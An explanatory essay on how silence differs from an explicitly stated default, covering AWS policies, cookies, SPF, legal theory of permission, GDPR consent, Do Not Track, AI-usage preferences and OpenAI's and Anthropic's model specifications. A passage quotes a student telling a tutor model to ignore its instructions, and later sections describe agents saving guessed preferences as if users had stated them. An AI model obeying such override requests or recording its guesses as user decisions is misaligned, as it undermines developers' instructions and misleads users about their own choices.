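Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, controls access through *policies*, which are documents whose statements allow or deny particular actions. If no policy allows a request, AWS refuses it by default. Its documentation calls this an *implicit deny*, whereas a written Deny statement is an *explicit deny*. An Allow statement overrides an implicit deny but not an explicit one.

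Suppose Maya wants to read a file in a storage area, called a bucket, that belongs to the same AWS account as she does. Both her own policy and the bucket's policy can affect the request:

| Maya's policy | Bucket's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant statement | No relevant statement | Refused |
| Deny | No relevant statement | Refused |
| No relevant statement | Allow for Maya | Permitted |
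| Deny | Allow for Maya | Refused |

We can model this rule by putting the possible contents in the order ⊥ < Allow < Deny and taking the highest one found in either policy. The "or else" operator doesn't describe the rule, because neither policy ranks above the other. AWS refuses the request if the highest is ⊥ or Deny, so the two have the same result on their own. If the other policy contains Allow, however, AWS grants the request with ⊥ and refuses it with Deny.

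This arrangement lets the owner of a bucket share files without editing every colleague's policy, while a security team can still impose prohibitions that the owner cannot undo. It also means that nobody can safely write out the default by adding a Deny for each action that a policy omits. Access would look the same that day, but grants in other policies would stop working. In the policies that an organisation uses to cap what its accounts may do, however, an action needs an Allow, so omitting it blocks the request just as a Deny would.

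Browser cookies have a default that cannot be written out. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a browser, which sends it back with later requests. The `SameSite` attribute determines whether the browser also sends the cookie when another website starts the request. With `SameSite=Lax`, the browser sends the cookie when a user follows a link to the site, but not when a form on another website submits data to the site. `SameSite=None` allows both.

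Chrome originally treated a cookie without the `SameSite` attribute as `None`. In 2020 Google began changing the default to `Lax`, mainly to protect users from attacks in which one website submits a form to another in their name. Sites that explicitly set `None` kept the old behaviour as long as they also restricted the cookie to encrypted connections.

The new default came with an exception. For the first two minutes after a site sets a cookie with no `SameSite` attribute, Chrome also sends it with a form submission that brings the user to the site from another one. The exception doesn't apply to a cookie with an explicit `SameSite=Lax`. Google added the exception as a temporary measure because some login and payment systems depended on the old behaviour.

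For example, a shop might set a cookie at 12:00:00 and send the customer to a bank, which returns the customer to the shop by submitting a form.

| Time of return | No `SameSite` attribute | `SameSite=Lax` |
|---|---|---|
| 12:01:30 | Chrome sends the cookie | Chrome doesn't send it |
| 12:03:00 | Chrome doesn't send it | Chrome doesn't send it |

At 12:01:30, the shop recognises the customer only if its developers left the attribute out. The two versions are not even equal now, in the sense defined earlier. Because people commonly say that Chrome's default is `Lax`, a developer or an agent could reasonably write that value believing it changes nothing. The change might break a quick payment. It would also close a two-minute gap in the protection against forged form submissions, which might be a good reason to make it deliberately.

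### A standard that requires equal treatment

The email standard SPF (Sender Policy Framework) takes the opposite approach. It lets the owner of an internet domain list the servers that may send mail from it, so that receiving servers can detect forged senders. Scott Kitterman wrote the current version, RFC 7208, in 2014.

If a domain has no SPF record, the receiving server's check returns "none". If the owner has published a record but makes no claim about the server that sent the message, the check returns "neutral". An owner can request this explicitly by ending the record with `?all`, as in:

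```
v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 ?all
```

Mail from 192.0.2.10 passes, and mail from any other address gets a neutral result. The outcome is the same if the owner leaves out `?all`, because the standard defaults to neutral when nothing in the record matches.

RFC 7208 requires receivers to treat "neutral" exactly like "none" and keeps the two names only for information. If a receiver becomes stricter about domains with no record, it has to become equally strict about neutral results. The two therefore stay equal when the receiver's policy changes, unlike an unset effort level and a default one saved in a settings file. A receiver can still log which result it got, preserving the information about what the domain owner published.

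The standard explains that treating "neutral" more harshly would discourage domain owners from testing SPF. A company may not know every server that sends mail in its name. An outside firm might send its newsletters, and an old machine in a branch office might send its invoices. With `?all`, the company can publish an incomplete list and look for legitimate mail from servers it forgot before it switches to `-all`, which tells receivers that all other servers are unauthorised. If receivers penalised neutral mail, invoices from the forgotten machine would be more likely to go to spam than if the company had published nothing, which would give cautious owners a reason not to start testing.

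## Silence and explicit statement in permission, consent and law

SPF needs a special rule to make a published "neutral" count the same as no record. In law, silence and express permission can also look alike, because a person who does the act breaks no rule in either case. The difference can matter when another authority makes its own rule, or when somebody has to prove what a person agreed to.

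### Weak and strong permission

The philosopher G. H. von Wright (1963), in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, started from the observation that nobody can list every possible act. New kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change, and a lawmaker never considers most of them. He therefore separated the acts that an authority has commanded, permitted or prohibited, which he called "subject to norm", from all the others. This gave him two definitions:

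- An act is *weakly permitted* if no norm forbids it.
- An act is *strongly permitted* if no norm forbids it and it is subject to norm.

Every strongly permitted act is also weakly permitted, but an act that a lawmaker has never considered is only weakly permitted. Von Wright held that weak permission isn't a norm at all. The unconsidered act corresponds to an unset setting. A strong permission resembles an explicit default if the system allows whatever it doesn't forbid.

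Von Wright had earlier believed that permission was just the absence of a prohibition, but he now called that view a serious error. A strong permission, he wrote, means roughly that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. He added that a permission can also follow logically from other norms without the authority noticing. A city that orders residents to clear snow from the pavement has also permitted them to clear it, even if no ordinance contains the permission.

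A legal system can have a default too. On one reading, the principle *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without a law") means that a system permits everything it doesn't forbid. Von Wright treated this as an additional norm that a system may or may not contain. A system that contains it has no gaps, much as a program with a built-in default always has an effective value.

The opposite default, that everything not permitted is forbidden, leads to a contradiction. If no norm permits flying a drone in a park and no norm permits refraining from it, this rule forbids both. Von Wright noted that a weaker version, in which only the *doing* of an act needs a permission, avoids this. The implicit deny in AWS follows the weaker version by refusing any request that no policy allows.

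### A city and a district

Suppose that a city wrote its park rules before small drones existed, and that its districts can add rules for their own parks. Everything that neither of them forbids is allowed. One district receives complaints about noise and bans drones. Whether the ban works depends on what the city has done:

| City's rules on drones | Before the district acts | After the district's ban |
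|---|---|---|
| No mention | Allowed | Forbidden in that district |
| Express permission, binding on districts | Allowed | Allowed |
| Express ban | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The first two rows give the same result until the district makes a rule. If the city outranks the district, the precedence formula for settings applies: city ▷ district ▷ allowed. The district's rule then takes effect if the city is silent, but not if the city has explicitly written down the default.

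Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, two Argentine legal theorists, used hierarchies like this one to explain what an express permission adds where nothing was forbidden. The permission can limit what a lower authority may later prohibit. For example, a constitution that guarantees a freedom before any statute has restricted it limits a parliament's power to restrict it later.

The permission doesn't bind the city itself in the same way. A later city council can repeal it and impose a ban, just as the owner of a settings file can edit a pinned value.

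The outcome also depends on how much the city meant to grant. Von Wright distinguished three strengths of strong permission. In a *toleration*, the authority declares that it won't interfere but offers no protection against anyone else, so if the city merely tolerates drones, the district's ban might stand. In a *right*, the authority also forbids others to hinder the act, so the ban fails if the right binds districts. In a *claim*, it orders others to make the act possible, so somebody may have to provide a field to fly in. A word such as "allowed" in the city's rules could express any of these, so a clerk who adds it to record the existing position may grant more than the city intended.

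### Whether strong permission is a separate kind of norm

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that a permission guides conduct only as an exception to a prohibition. If nothing forbids drones, telling residents that they may fly them does not change what they must do. Alchourrón and Bulygin could reply that a city's explicit permission still has an effect when a district within the city tries to ban drones, because the permission makes the ban invalid.

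A sceptic can reply that the city could replace "Residents may fly small drones in parks" with "No district may ban small drones in parks" and get the same table. The new ordinance contains only a prohibition, addressed to districts, so the supposed permission looks like shorthand for a limit on their powers. Monti (2013), in *Sin permiso*, reviewed the exchange and found Alchourrón and Bulygin's answers to Ross unsatisfactory. He concluded that theorists should abandon the distinction between weak and strong permission unless someone gives other reasons for keeping it.

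Von Wright had considered a similar reduction. A right is partly a prohibition on third parties, and a claim is partly a command to them, so only toleration is left to explain. Toleration might be the authority's promise not to interfere. But the norm would then bind the authority and not the person given permission, and von Wright was unsure whether anyone can, strictly speaking, issue a prohibition to themselves. He found the reduction attractive but left the question open and kept permission as a separate category in his logic. Logicians still work with the distinction. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023), in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, prove results that characterise strong permission in formal systems for reasoning about norms.

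Ross's objection is somewhat persuasive as an account of what kinds of norm exist, but it doesn't make the city's sentence equivalent to silence. A city that has enacted "No district may ban small drones" gets a different result from a city that has enacted nothing. However theorists classify the sentence, a clerk deciding whether it is safe to add needs to know about that difference.

### Silence and pre-ticked boxes in EU law

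An individual can also give permission, for example for a company to use their personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, consent is one of several legal grounds for using such data. It must be a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Recital 32, an explanatory passage at the start of the regulation, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent.

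The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied the rule in *Planet49* (2019). Planet49 ran a promotional lottery on a German website. Entrants typed their names and addresses on a page with a pre-ticked box for accepting advertising cookies. A consumer federation sued. A higher regional court in Frankfurt found nothing wrong with the box, reasoning that users would realise they could untick it and that the accompanying text was clear. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then referred the question to the CJEU, which held that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent.

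The law refers to an "indication" of a person's wishes, which the court took to imply that the person does something, and leaving a tick in place involves no action. The court also thought it practically impossible to establish whether a user who left the tick had meant to agree, since the user might not have read the text or even noticed the box. Planet49 argued that users had acted by pressing the button to enter the lottery. The court replied that consent must relate specifically to the data processing and cannot be inferred from a wish to do something else.

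The judgment also describes a change of default. The EU's cookie rule originally gave users only a right to refuse, so a website could proceed if they did nothing. A 2009 amendment required that the user has "given his or her consent", so silence was no longer enough.

The CJEU examined proof of consent more closely in *Orange România SA v Autoritatea Națională de Supraveghere a Prelucrării Datelor* (2020). Romania's data protection authority had fined Orange, a mobile phone company, for keeping copies of customers' identity documents without showing that the customers had agreed. The contracts contained a clause recording the customer's consent, and the box beside it was crossed in some contracts but not in others. Customers who objected were supposed to sign a separate form recording their refusal.

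Under the GDPR, a company that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate it. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment in Case C-61/19* (2020), a signed contract with a clause stating that the customer has consented doesn't demonstrate valid consent if the company ticked the box for that clause before the customer signed, or if it misled the customer about whether they could refuse and still get a contract.

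In both cases the final record contained a tick. The rule therefore needs more information than field presence, because a program that records only whether a box has a value would treat these situations alike:

| How the tick got there | Stored value | Valid consent? |
|---|---|---|
| The person ticked the box | `true` | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
| The company ticked it and the person left it | `true` | No |
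| The company ticked it before the person signed | `true` | The signed contract doesn't show it |

Recital 32 of the GDPR names "choosing technical settings" as one possible way to consent. An entry such as `share_usage_data: true` in a settings file might therefore be evidence of consent if the user chose it. But suppose an update saves the same line for everyone, including users who never opened the privacy page, because `true` is the current default. Anyone who later reads the file without knowing about the update could mistake the software's default for the user's decision.

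An AI agent can create a similar record if it ticks the cookie box while entering a lottery for someone. The person asked only to enter the lottery, which in *Planet49* wasn't enough to count as consent to cookies. If the person had also told the agent to accept advertising cookies, that instruction might be the clear statement the law requires, and the agent would only be passing it on. The tick would be identical in both cases, so proof of consent would depend on a record of the instruction. This is an inference from the two judgments, in which companies had ticked the boxes, not software working for the customer.

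### Deemed consent in organ donation

Some laws treat silence as agreement. Since May 2020, England has treated most adults as consenting to organ donation after death unless they have recorded a refusal or belong to an excluded group. People can still register a decision to donate, which is like explicitly setting an option to its default value, "yes".

A registered decision to donate and deemed consent both permit donation in law, but families respond to them differently. Specialist nurses consult the relatives before any donation, and in practice donation doesn't go ahead if the family objects. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the donor register, has reported in recent years that about nine in ten families support donation when the patient had registered a decision to donate, but closer to half do when consent is only deemed.

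The gap doesn't measure the effect of registration alone, because people who register may also have discussed donation with their relatives or come from families that already favour it. Still, relatives would understandably find a registered decision more helpful, because it records what the patient wanted and spares them from having to work it out when they can no longer ask, as they must under deemed consent.

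If officials copied the default into the register for everyone who had not chosen, they would destroy that evidence. A nurse looking up a patient would find "yes" whether or not the patient had ever thought about donation. Families might reasonably give less weight to all the entries, including the ones people had made themselves.

### The Do Not Track dispute

Do Not Track was a signal that a browser could send with each request to a website, though websites were free to ignore it. `DNT: 1` meant that the user preferred not to be tracked, and `DNT: 0` meant that the user preferred to allow tracking. If the user had made no choice, the browser was supposed to send nothing.

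In May 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would have Do Not Track on by default. Dean Hachamovitch, who was in charge of the browser, called this "private by default", according to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*. Other major browsers required users to turn the signal on. In a message to the standard's mailing list, James Grimmelmann of New York Law School compared Microsoft's description of its setup process with the August draft of the standard. The draft said that browsers should send a preference only when it "reflects a deliberate choice by the user". People setting up Windows could accept "Express Settings", which turned the signal on, or customise the settings and choose for themselves.

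Roy Fielding, a developer of the Apache web server and one of the draft's editors, then changed Apache to discard the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10. The Register's *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting* (2012) put Apache's share at about 60% of websites. IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals, quoted his reasoning: "The only reason DNT exists is to express a non-default option." He argued that the signal protects nobody unless websites believe a real person chose it.

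A site might doubt a Do Not Track signal if the browser sends it by default. Suppose that 1,000 people use a browser and 100 of them would turn Do Not Track on themselves. If the default is unset, sites receive the signal only from the 100 people who chose it. If the default is on and 20 people turn it off, sites receive the signal from 980 people and can't tell which of them, only about 10%, would have turned it on themselves.

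The other 880 people didn't necessarily want tracking. The campaign group EDRi pointed to evidence that an overwhelming number of users don't expect websites to track their browsing. It also argued that users who accepted Express Settings after reading that these settings turn on Do Not Track appeared to be making a deliberate choice. EDRi wanted the standard to make `DNT: 1` the default.

Fielding's remedy had a flaw similar to the one he complained of. He put the rule in Apache's default configuration file, so a server owner who never edited that file would discard the signal without having decided to. The rule also discarded signals from people who had deliberately turned Do Not Track on. A later Apache release disabled the rule.

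Microsoft (2015) eventually removed Do Not Track from Express Settings. It explained that websites could otherwise argue that the signal didn't reflect the user's preference and refuse to honour it. Users could still turn it on themselves.

The final text, Fielding and Singer's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), required browsers to leave the tracking preference unset by default, unless choosing a particular browser itself implied a preference. For example, choosing a general browser called SuperFred would not imply one, but choosing a browser called SuperDoNotTrack might. Other software that changed a browser's configuration could not alter the preference unless users explicitly chose that preference by installing and enabling the software, or the software met all the requirements on browsers. If this rule were applied to an AI agent asked to change a browser's home page, the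 agent could not set a tracking preference as a side effect.

Fielding and Singer also let websites interpret a missing signal according to local law and circumstances. A site that receives no signal may have to ask before tracking anyone in a country that requires consent, but can go ahead in a country that allows tracking until someone objects. A developer in the second country who wrote out the apparent default as `DNT: 0` would therefore tell sites in the first that the user prefers to allow tracking.

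The working group closed in 2019 because too few browsers and websites had adopted the system. With its successor, Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser sends a single value, `Sec-GPC: 1`, to ask a site not to sell or share personal data. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a site must treat `Sec-GPC: 0` as if the browser had sent nothing, so stating the default has the same effect as leaving it unset, as with SPF.

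GPC has a looser test for what counts as a preference. Under *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025), a draft from the web standards body W3C, a browser should send what it "best believes" the person prefers. Websites also have less room to dismiss the signal, because California has required businesses to honour it since 2021. Compliance is still poor. PPC Land reports that a March 2026 audit of 7,634 popular websites found that 55% set advertising cookies despite an active signal. From January 2027, another California law will require browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal. CalPrivacy's *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026) explains how people can meanwhile add the signal through a plug-in and check that it is on.

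### Preferences about the use of content by AI

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing a common way for website owners, artists and publishers to state their preferences about AI companies' use of their work. The September 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three categories of use: training generative AI models, giving content to such models as input, and search. A statement can allow or disallow each of them. For example, `train-ai=y, search=n` allows training, disallows search and leaves the use of content as model input unstated.

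Keller and Thomson's draft vocabulary gives an unstated preference the value "unknown". They let recipients assign a default but take "no position on what default might be assigned". They intend the vocabulary for countries where a stated preference creates legal obligations and for countries where it doesn't, so a single default could conflict with the law somewhere. The draft also leaves open whether recipients should follow explicit preferences.

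Several parties can make statements about the same work. If any of them disallows a use, the combined result is "disallowed". Otherwise, a single permission makes it "allowed". For a photograph on a website, this gives:

| Photographer | Website | Combined preference on training |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated | Unstated | Unknown |
| Allow | Unstated | Allowed |
| Unstated | Disallow | Disallowed |
| Allow | Disallow | Disallowed |

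AWS combines its policies in the same way but treats silence as a refusal, whereas the IETF draft passes "unknown" on to the recipient.

An AI company that trains on anything whose status is unknown will use the photograph in the first two rows. If the company later treats "unknown" as a refusal, it will stop using the photograph in the first row but can continue in the second. A publishing tool that wrote `train-ai=y` for every photographer who had not chosen would therefore record a permission they never gave, which would still apply after the company changed its default. Writing `train-ai=n` for them would instead record a refusal they never made, which would override a website's permission.

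The recipient may not be able to tell that a tool was responsible. Keller and Thomson warn that nobody should assume where a preference came from unless its source is explicitly identified. A statement might express the sender's own preference, someone else's, or a combination. Their draft has no equivalent of the Do Not Track rule that only a deliberate choice should produce a signal.

Mistakes in the text can also turn an explicit preference into an unknown one. If a publisher writes `search="n"` instead of `search=n`, the value has the wrong type, and the recipient must treat the preference as unknown without reporting an error. A capital letter in a category name prevents the recipient from parsing the statement, so every preference in it becomes unknown. In either case, the publisher may believe they have refused permission, but the recipient can't tell that they made any decision.

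The working group has not yet agreed on the vocabulary or on this way of handling missing preferences, and the draft expires in March 2027 unless someone replaces it. Even if the draft becomes a standard, a contract can override a general statement. For example, a publisher could disallow training for everyone and expressly permit it for one company that has bought a licence.

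## What models should do when their instructions are silent

The IETF draft leaves each AI company to decide what an unknown preference means. Companies that build language models face a similar decision about prompts. Someone who asks for help with a letter of complaint rarely specifies how long it should be or how angry it should sound, so the model has to decide. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their models should fill such gaps. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the latest edition of its document, says this work matters because models will need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address as they take more consequential actions.

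### Five levels of authority

OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec, and the current edition dates from 29 October 2026. The edition of a year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. From highest to lowest, they are:

1. *Root*: rules that nobody can override in a conversation
2. *System*: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary, for example by product or by the user's age
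3. *Developer*: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model, and some defaults that developers can explicitly override
4. *User*: instructions from the person using the application, and some defaults that users or developers can explicitly override
5. *Guideline*: defaults that context alone can override

The current edition keeps all five, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, although OpenAI moved the principle on side effects from root to user level. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

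User-level defaults and guidelines both apply when nobody has asked for anything else, but they differ in what it takes to change them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts tone and style at guideline level, where a model can adapt to hints. It puts truthfulness and objectivity at user level, where only an explicit instruction counts, so that a model's factual stance doesn't drift unnoticed.

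Suppose a user complains about their landlord in slang and then asks whether rent control works. The model can pick up the informal tone without being told to, but it should still answer the question objectively, even if it suspects the user would enjoy a one-sided answer. It can argue one side if the user writes "make the case for rent control". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 2026 edition of the Model Spec keeps the rule against inferring that people want a particular perspective merely from what the model thinks they would like to hear.

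The "or else" operator from the settings formula can express the difference. Let s be what the user has explicitly asked for, i what the model infers from context, and d OpenAI's default. If no higher level has an instruction on the matter, then:

- for a guideline, the model should follow s ▷ i ▷ d
- for a user-level default, it should follow s ▷ d

When instructions leave something out, a language model guesses the missing preference from the rest of them, so the Spec has to regulate when such guesses count. A program that finds no timeout in its settings file doesn't infer from the other entries that the owner wants a short one.

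OpenAI argues that written defaults make behaviour more predictable than leaving these choices to the model's judgment. If someone asks for code, for example, a model might reasonably return just the program or add a long explanation, and people can plan around the answer more easily if it's usually the same. The company says it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at guideline level, to give users the most freedom and avoid being paternalistic.

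The latest edition also removes some defaults. The August 2026 edition included instructions to be warm and to use Markdown formatting. The new one drops most such rules and states, according to 日本時事新聞, that it deliberately leaves many details of style and personality to users' preferences. Mowshowitz objected that some of the deleted material was not about style. "Love humanity" and "be curious" had been whole sections at user level, so changing either behaviour required an explicit instruction. Traces of both remain in the new text, but without a written default, a behaviour depends more on training and context.

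These rules describe what OpenAI wants, and the company acknowledges that its models don't fully comply yet. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with prompts written to probe the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used other models to grade the answers. It found significant and consistent discrepancies between the guidelines and the models' behaviour.

### A request to talk like a pirate

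The October 2025 edition gives an example of context overriding a guideline. By default the model avoids swearing, but a user who asks it to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides that guideline, because realistic pirates swear.

Suppose a developer building a storytelling app includes the line "Avoid profanity" in the prompt. The model would have avoided profanity anyway, so the line is an explicit default and doesn't change how the app behaves in ordinary conversations. But under the Spec, an instruction takes its authority from the message that contains it. Because this one is in a developer's message, it outranks the user's instructions.

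| Where the rule against profanity is written | User asks for a realistic pirate | User asks outright for swearing |
|---|---|---|
| In the Spec, as a guideline | The pirate swears | The pirate swears |
| In the Spec, as a user-level default (hypothetical) | The pirate doesn't swear | The pirate swears |
| In the developer's prompt | The pirate probably doesn't swear | The pirate probably doesn't swear |

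OpenAI's example covers only the request in the first row, and the other results are inferences from its rules. In the last row, the developer's line blocks the layer below it, as `timeout: 30` did. The 2026 edition retired most of the detailed style guidance, but context can still override a guideline, and developers still outrank users. A developer who repeats any guideline could therefore block the layer below in the same way.

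### Whether a repeated default binds the user

There is a reasonable case that the pirate should swear anyway. The Spec requires models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and to consider its context. The developer may have copied "Avoid profanity" from a template, or may only have wanted to stop the model from swearing unprompted. OpenAI's own rule against swearing already makes an exception when a user's request calls for swearing. A developer who restates the rule might expect that exception to remain, and might be surprised that users had lost it.

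One reply is that a developer who was happy with the default had no need to write the line. People usually give instructions for a reason, and a model can't tell whether this one came from a template or was added after a complaint about swearing in a children's story.

The Spec's examples don't settle the matter. In one, a developer has told the model to act as a maths tutor and give hints instead of solutions. When a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints. But that student is asking for exactly what the developer wanted to withhold, while the person who asks for a pirate may not be undermining anything the developer intended.

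The disagreement is about what "Avoid profanity" means. If it means "avoid profanity whatever the user asks for", it conflicts with the user's request, and the developer's instruction takes precedence. If it means "don't swear without a good reason", there is no conflict to resolve. With nothing else in the prompt, the stricter meaning seems the safer guess, because a pirate who says "blast" will disappoint some users, but one who swears in a school's reading app could lose the developer a customer. If the prompt also describes the app as gritty historical fiction for adults, the looser meaning becomes more plausible.

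The developer can avoid the problem by adding a few words. "Avoid profanity, even if the user asks for it" binds users. "Avoid profanity unless the user's request calls for it" comes close to the original guideline. "Avoid profanity unless the user asks for it" is less clear, because someone who asks for a realistic pirate hasn't literally asked for profanity. The developer could also state that users may request profanity, which would be a strong permission in von Wright's sense.

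A developer's prompt can also restrict users on subjects it doesn't mention. In another of the Spec's examples, the developer tells the model only that it is an agent for a recipe app and gives recipes and culinary advice. A user asks for the latest sports news. No instruction forbids the subject, but OpenAI wants the model to decline and offer help with cooking, because an off-topic request goes against the spirit of the developer's prompt. A model therefore can't treat every subject that a prompt doesn't mention as unset, because the application's purpose sometimes determines how the model should respond.

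### Operators and silent prompts in Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, an *operator* is a company or person who builds a product on Claude, usually by writing a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that Claude receives before the user's first message. Anthropic sets the outer limits on Claude's behaviour. Operators can adjust the defaults within those limits, and users can adjust them further within what the operator allows.

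The constitution separates two kinds of adjustment that the storytelling developer confused. An operator can change or restrict Claude's default behaviour, and can also expand or restrict what *users* may change. "Avoid profanity" clearly concerns Claude's behaviour, but it doesn't clearly concern users' permissions. The looser reading of the line therefore has somewhat more support than under the Spec, although Claude would still have to work out what the operator most plausibly wanted.

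Anthropic also asks Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock behaviour outside its defaults than with instructions to be more conservative. Claude will therefore readily accept an unnecessary rule against profanity, but may scrutinise one that allows it. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it also means that cautious rules restating Claude's defaults can accumulate in a prompt without Claude giving anyone a reason to reconsider them.

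If there is no system prompt, Claude should take that as evidence that it is probably talking to a developer through Anthropic's API, and act as a good general collaborator for that audience. If there is a system prompt but it doesn't cover the user's request, Claude should judge what falls within the prompt's spirit. For example, if an operator's prompt is about customer service for a software product and a user asks a general coding question, Claude can typically help, because the operator would probably want it to.

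Both companies ask the model to estimate what the author of the prompt would have said. The software support example looks more permissive than OpenAI's recipe app example, where the model should turn down the question about sports. That difference doesn't show that the companies disagree, because coding is much closer to software support than sport is to cooking.

### When an agent writes down a preference that nobody stated

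An agent's guess does limited harm if it lasts for one conversation. But many agents now keep notes between conversations, and a note can make the guess look like the user's decision.

In an example from OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip from San Francisco to London without saying whether the flights should be non-stop. In the recommended answer, the assistant says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, lists its other assumptions, and asks for corrections before booking anything. Up to this point it has handled the gap well, because the user can see the assumption and change it.

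Suppose the user replies "looks good", and afterwards the agent saves a note for next time:

```
User prefers non-stop flights.
```

The user never said they preferred non-stop flights. They accepted a plan that included them, perhaps because their employer was paying or because they only looked at the dates. When they plan a family holiday six months later, the agent reads a note recording that preference and leaves out every flight with a connection, including one that costs half as much. The user has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Without the note, the agent might have shown both kinds or asked.

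The note turns an unset setting into an explicit one, so its value stays fixed even if the default later changes. Like the pre-ticked consent box in *Planet49*, it records a choice the user may never have made.

Instruction files carry the same risk in programming projects. Claude Code, for example, reads project instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and has a command that makes it examine a project and write that file. If the existing code is indented with two spaces, the agent can record this as an observation or as a rule, and a later agent will treat the two differently.

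| What happened | Note that creates a preference | Note that keeps the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent assumed non-stop flights, and the user accepted the plan | "User prefers non-stop flights" | "Booked non-stop to London in March. User didn't mention stops." |
| The user asked for one short summary before a meeting | "User prefers short answers" | No note |
| Existing files use two-space indentation | "Always indent with two spaces" | "Existing files use two-space indentation" |

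The note can also gain authority when an application passes it back to the model. Under the October 2025 Spec, the model's own messages and the output of its tools have no authority by themselves. But the Spec describes the user role as covering both what people type and other data that an application wants to supply. If an application pastes saved notes into a user message as plain text, the agent's guess has the same authority as a user's request. If it pastes them into the developer's message, the guess has more authority than the user's request. This is an inference from the rules, and an application can prevent the problem by marking the notes as quoted material.

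OpenAI added a section on context and memory to its Model Spec in October 2026 that covers much of this. The German trade site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarizes it. A model shouldn't store a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user presents it as one. It should distinguish what the user said from what it has concluded. Preferences it infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, which is why s comes before i in the formula for guidelines.

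These rules work only if the notes preserve the distinction. If an agent made up the note "User prefers non-stop flights" in an earlier session, a model that reads it later can't tell, so it can't give the note less weight than something the user really said. The agent has to record the difference when it writes the note. The general principle, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new edition, is that the model shouldn't treat its prediction of a user's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made".

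An agent that never saved anything would also be irritating, because people would have to repeat themselves, so the new section also asks models to carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations. An inferred preference can be useful too, if the agent records it as an inference. For example, "has chosen window seats on the last four flights" is a good reason to suggest a window seat, but the user's seat preference stays unset.

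Even a preference the user has stated can be hard to apply later. In one of the new edition's examples, described by 日本時事新聞, a user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now wants to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both simply placing the order and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would rather wait a while. A more serious example in the edition involves an agent that pays bills automatically. If a supplier's bank details change, the agent should check before paying, because the standing instruction to pay didn't cover that case.

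Users also forget their own instructions. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) recalls telling an AI research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in his field then began to appear as preprints and company white papers, which the tool filtered out for months. He noticed only because colleagues kept sending him papers it should have found. This is one anecdote, and he had at least written the rule himself. Someone whose agent wrote the rule would be even less likely to look for it.

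### What happens to requirements that a prompt leaves out

Developers who build applications on language models have to decide how much to specify in their prompts. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to the requirements developers leave out. Their experiments are directly relevant to deciding when to put a default into a prompt, although they didn't involve settings files.

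The researchers chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each, they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather or starting with a summary. Some came from real prompts, and others from a model asked to brainstorm problems or look for mistakes in earlier answers. Three people reviewed the candidates, and a requirement stayed if at least one reviewer considered it important. The researchers then wrote prompts that each contained ten of the 20 requirements, rotating them so that every requirement was present in some prompts and absent from others. Scripts and a language model checked whether the answers met each requirement. The model's verdicts agreed with human judgments 95.6% of the time.

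The main comparison covered GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini. When a prompt left out a requirement, the models' accuracy on it was on average 22.6% lower than when the prompt included it. But in 41.1% of cases the models still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did so more often for format requirements (70.7%) than for those, like the weather warning, that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%).

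Adding a requirement to a prompt is much like setting an explicit default when the model already meets that requirement almost every time. Real prompts seem to contain many such requirements. Among those that researchers took from developers' existing prompts, the models met 65.2% without being told to. If developers often write down what a model would do anyway, then "Avoid profanity" in a prompt for a pirate character is weak evidence that its author wanted anything beyond the usual behaviour.

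Writing a requirement down offers some protection when the model changes. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o released during 2024 and three generations of Llama 3 70B. Between versions, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, even the small update from the May to the August version of GPT-4o made the model 48% less likely to produce it. So a prompt that omits a requirement can work as well as one that states it until the model is updated.

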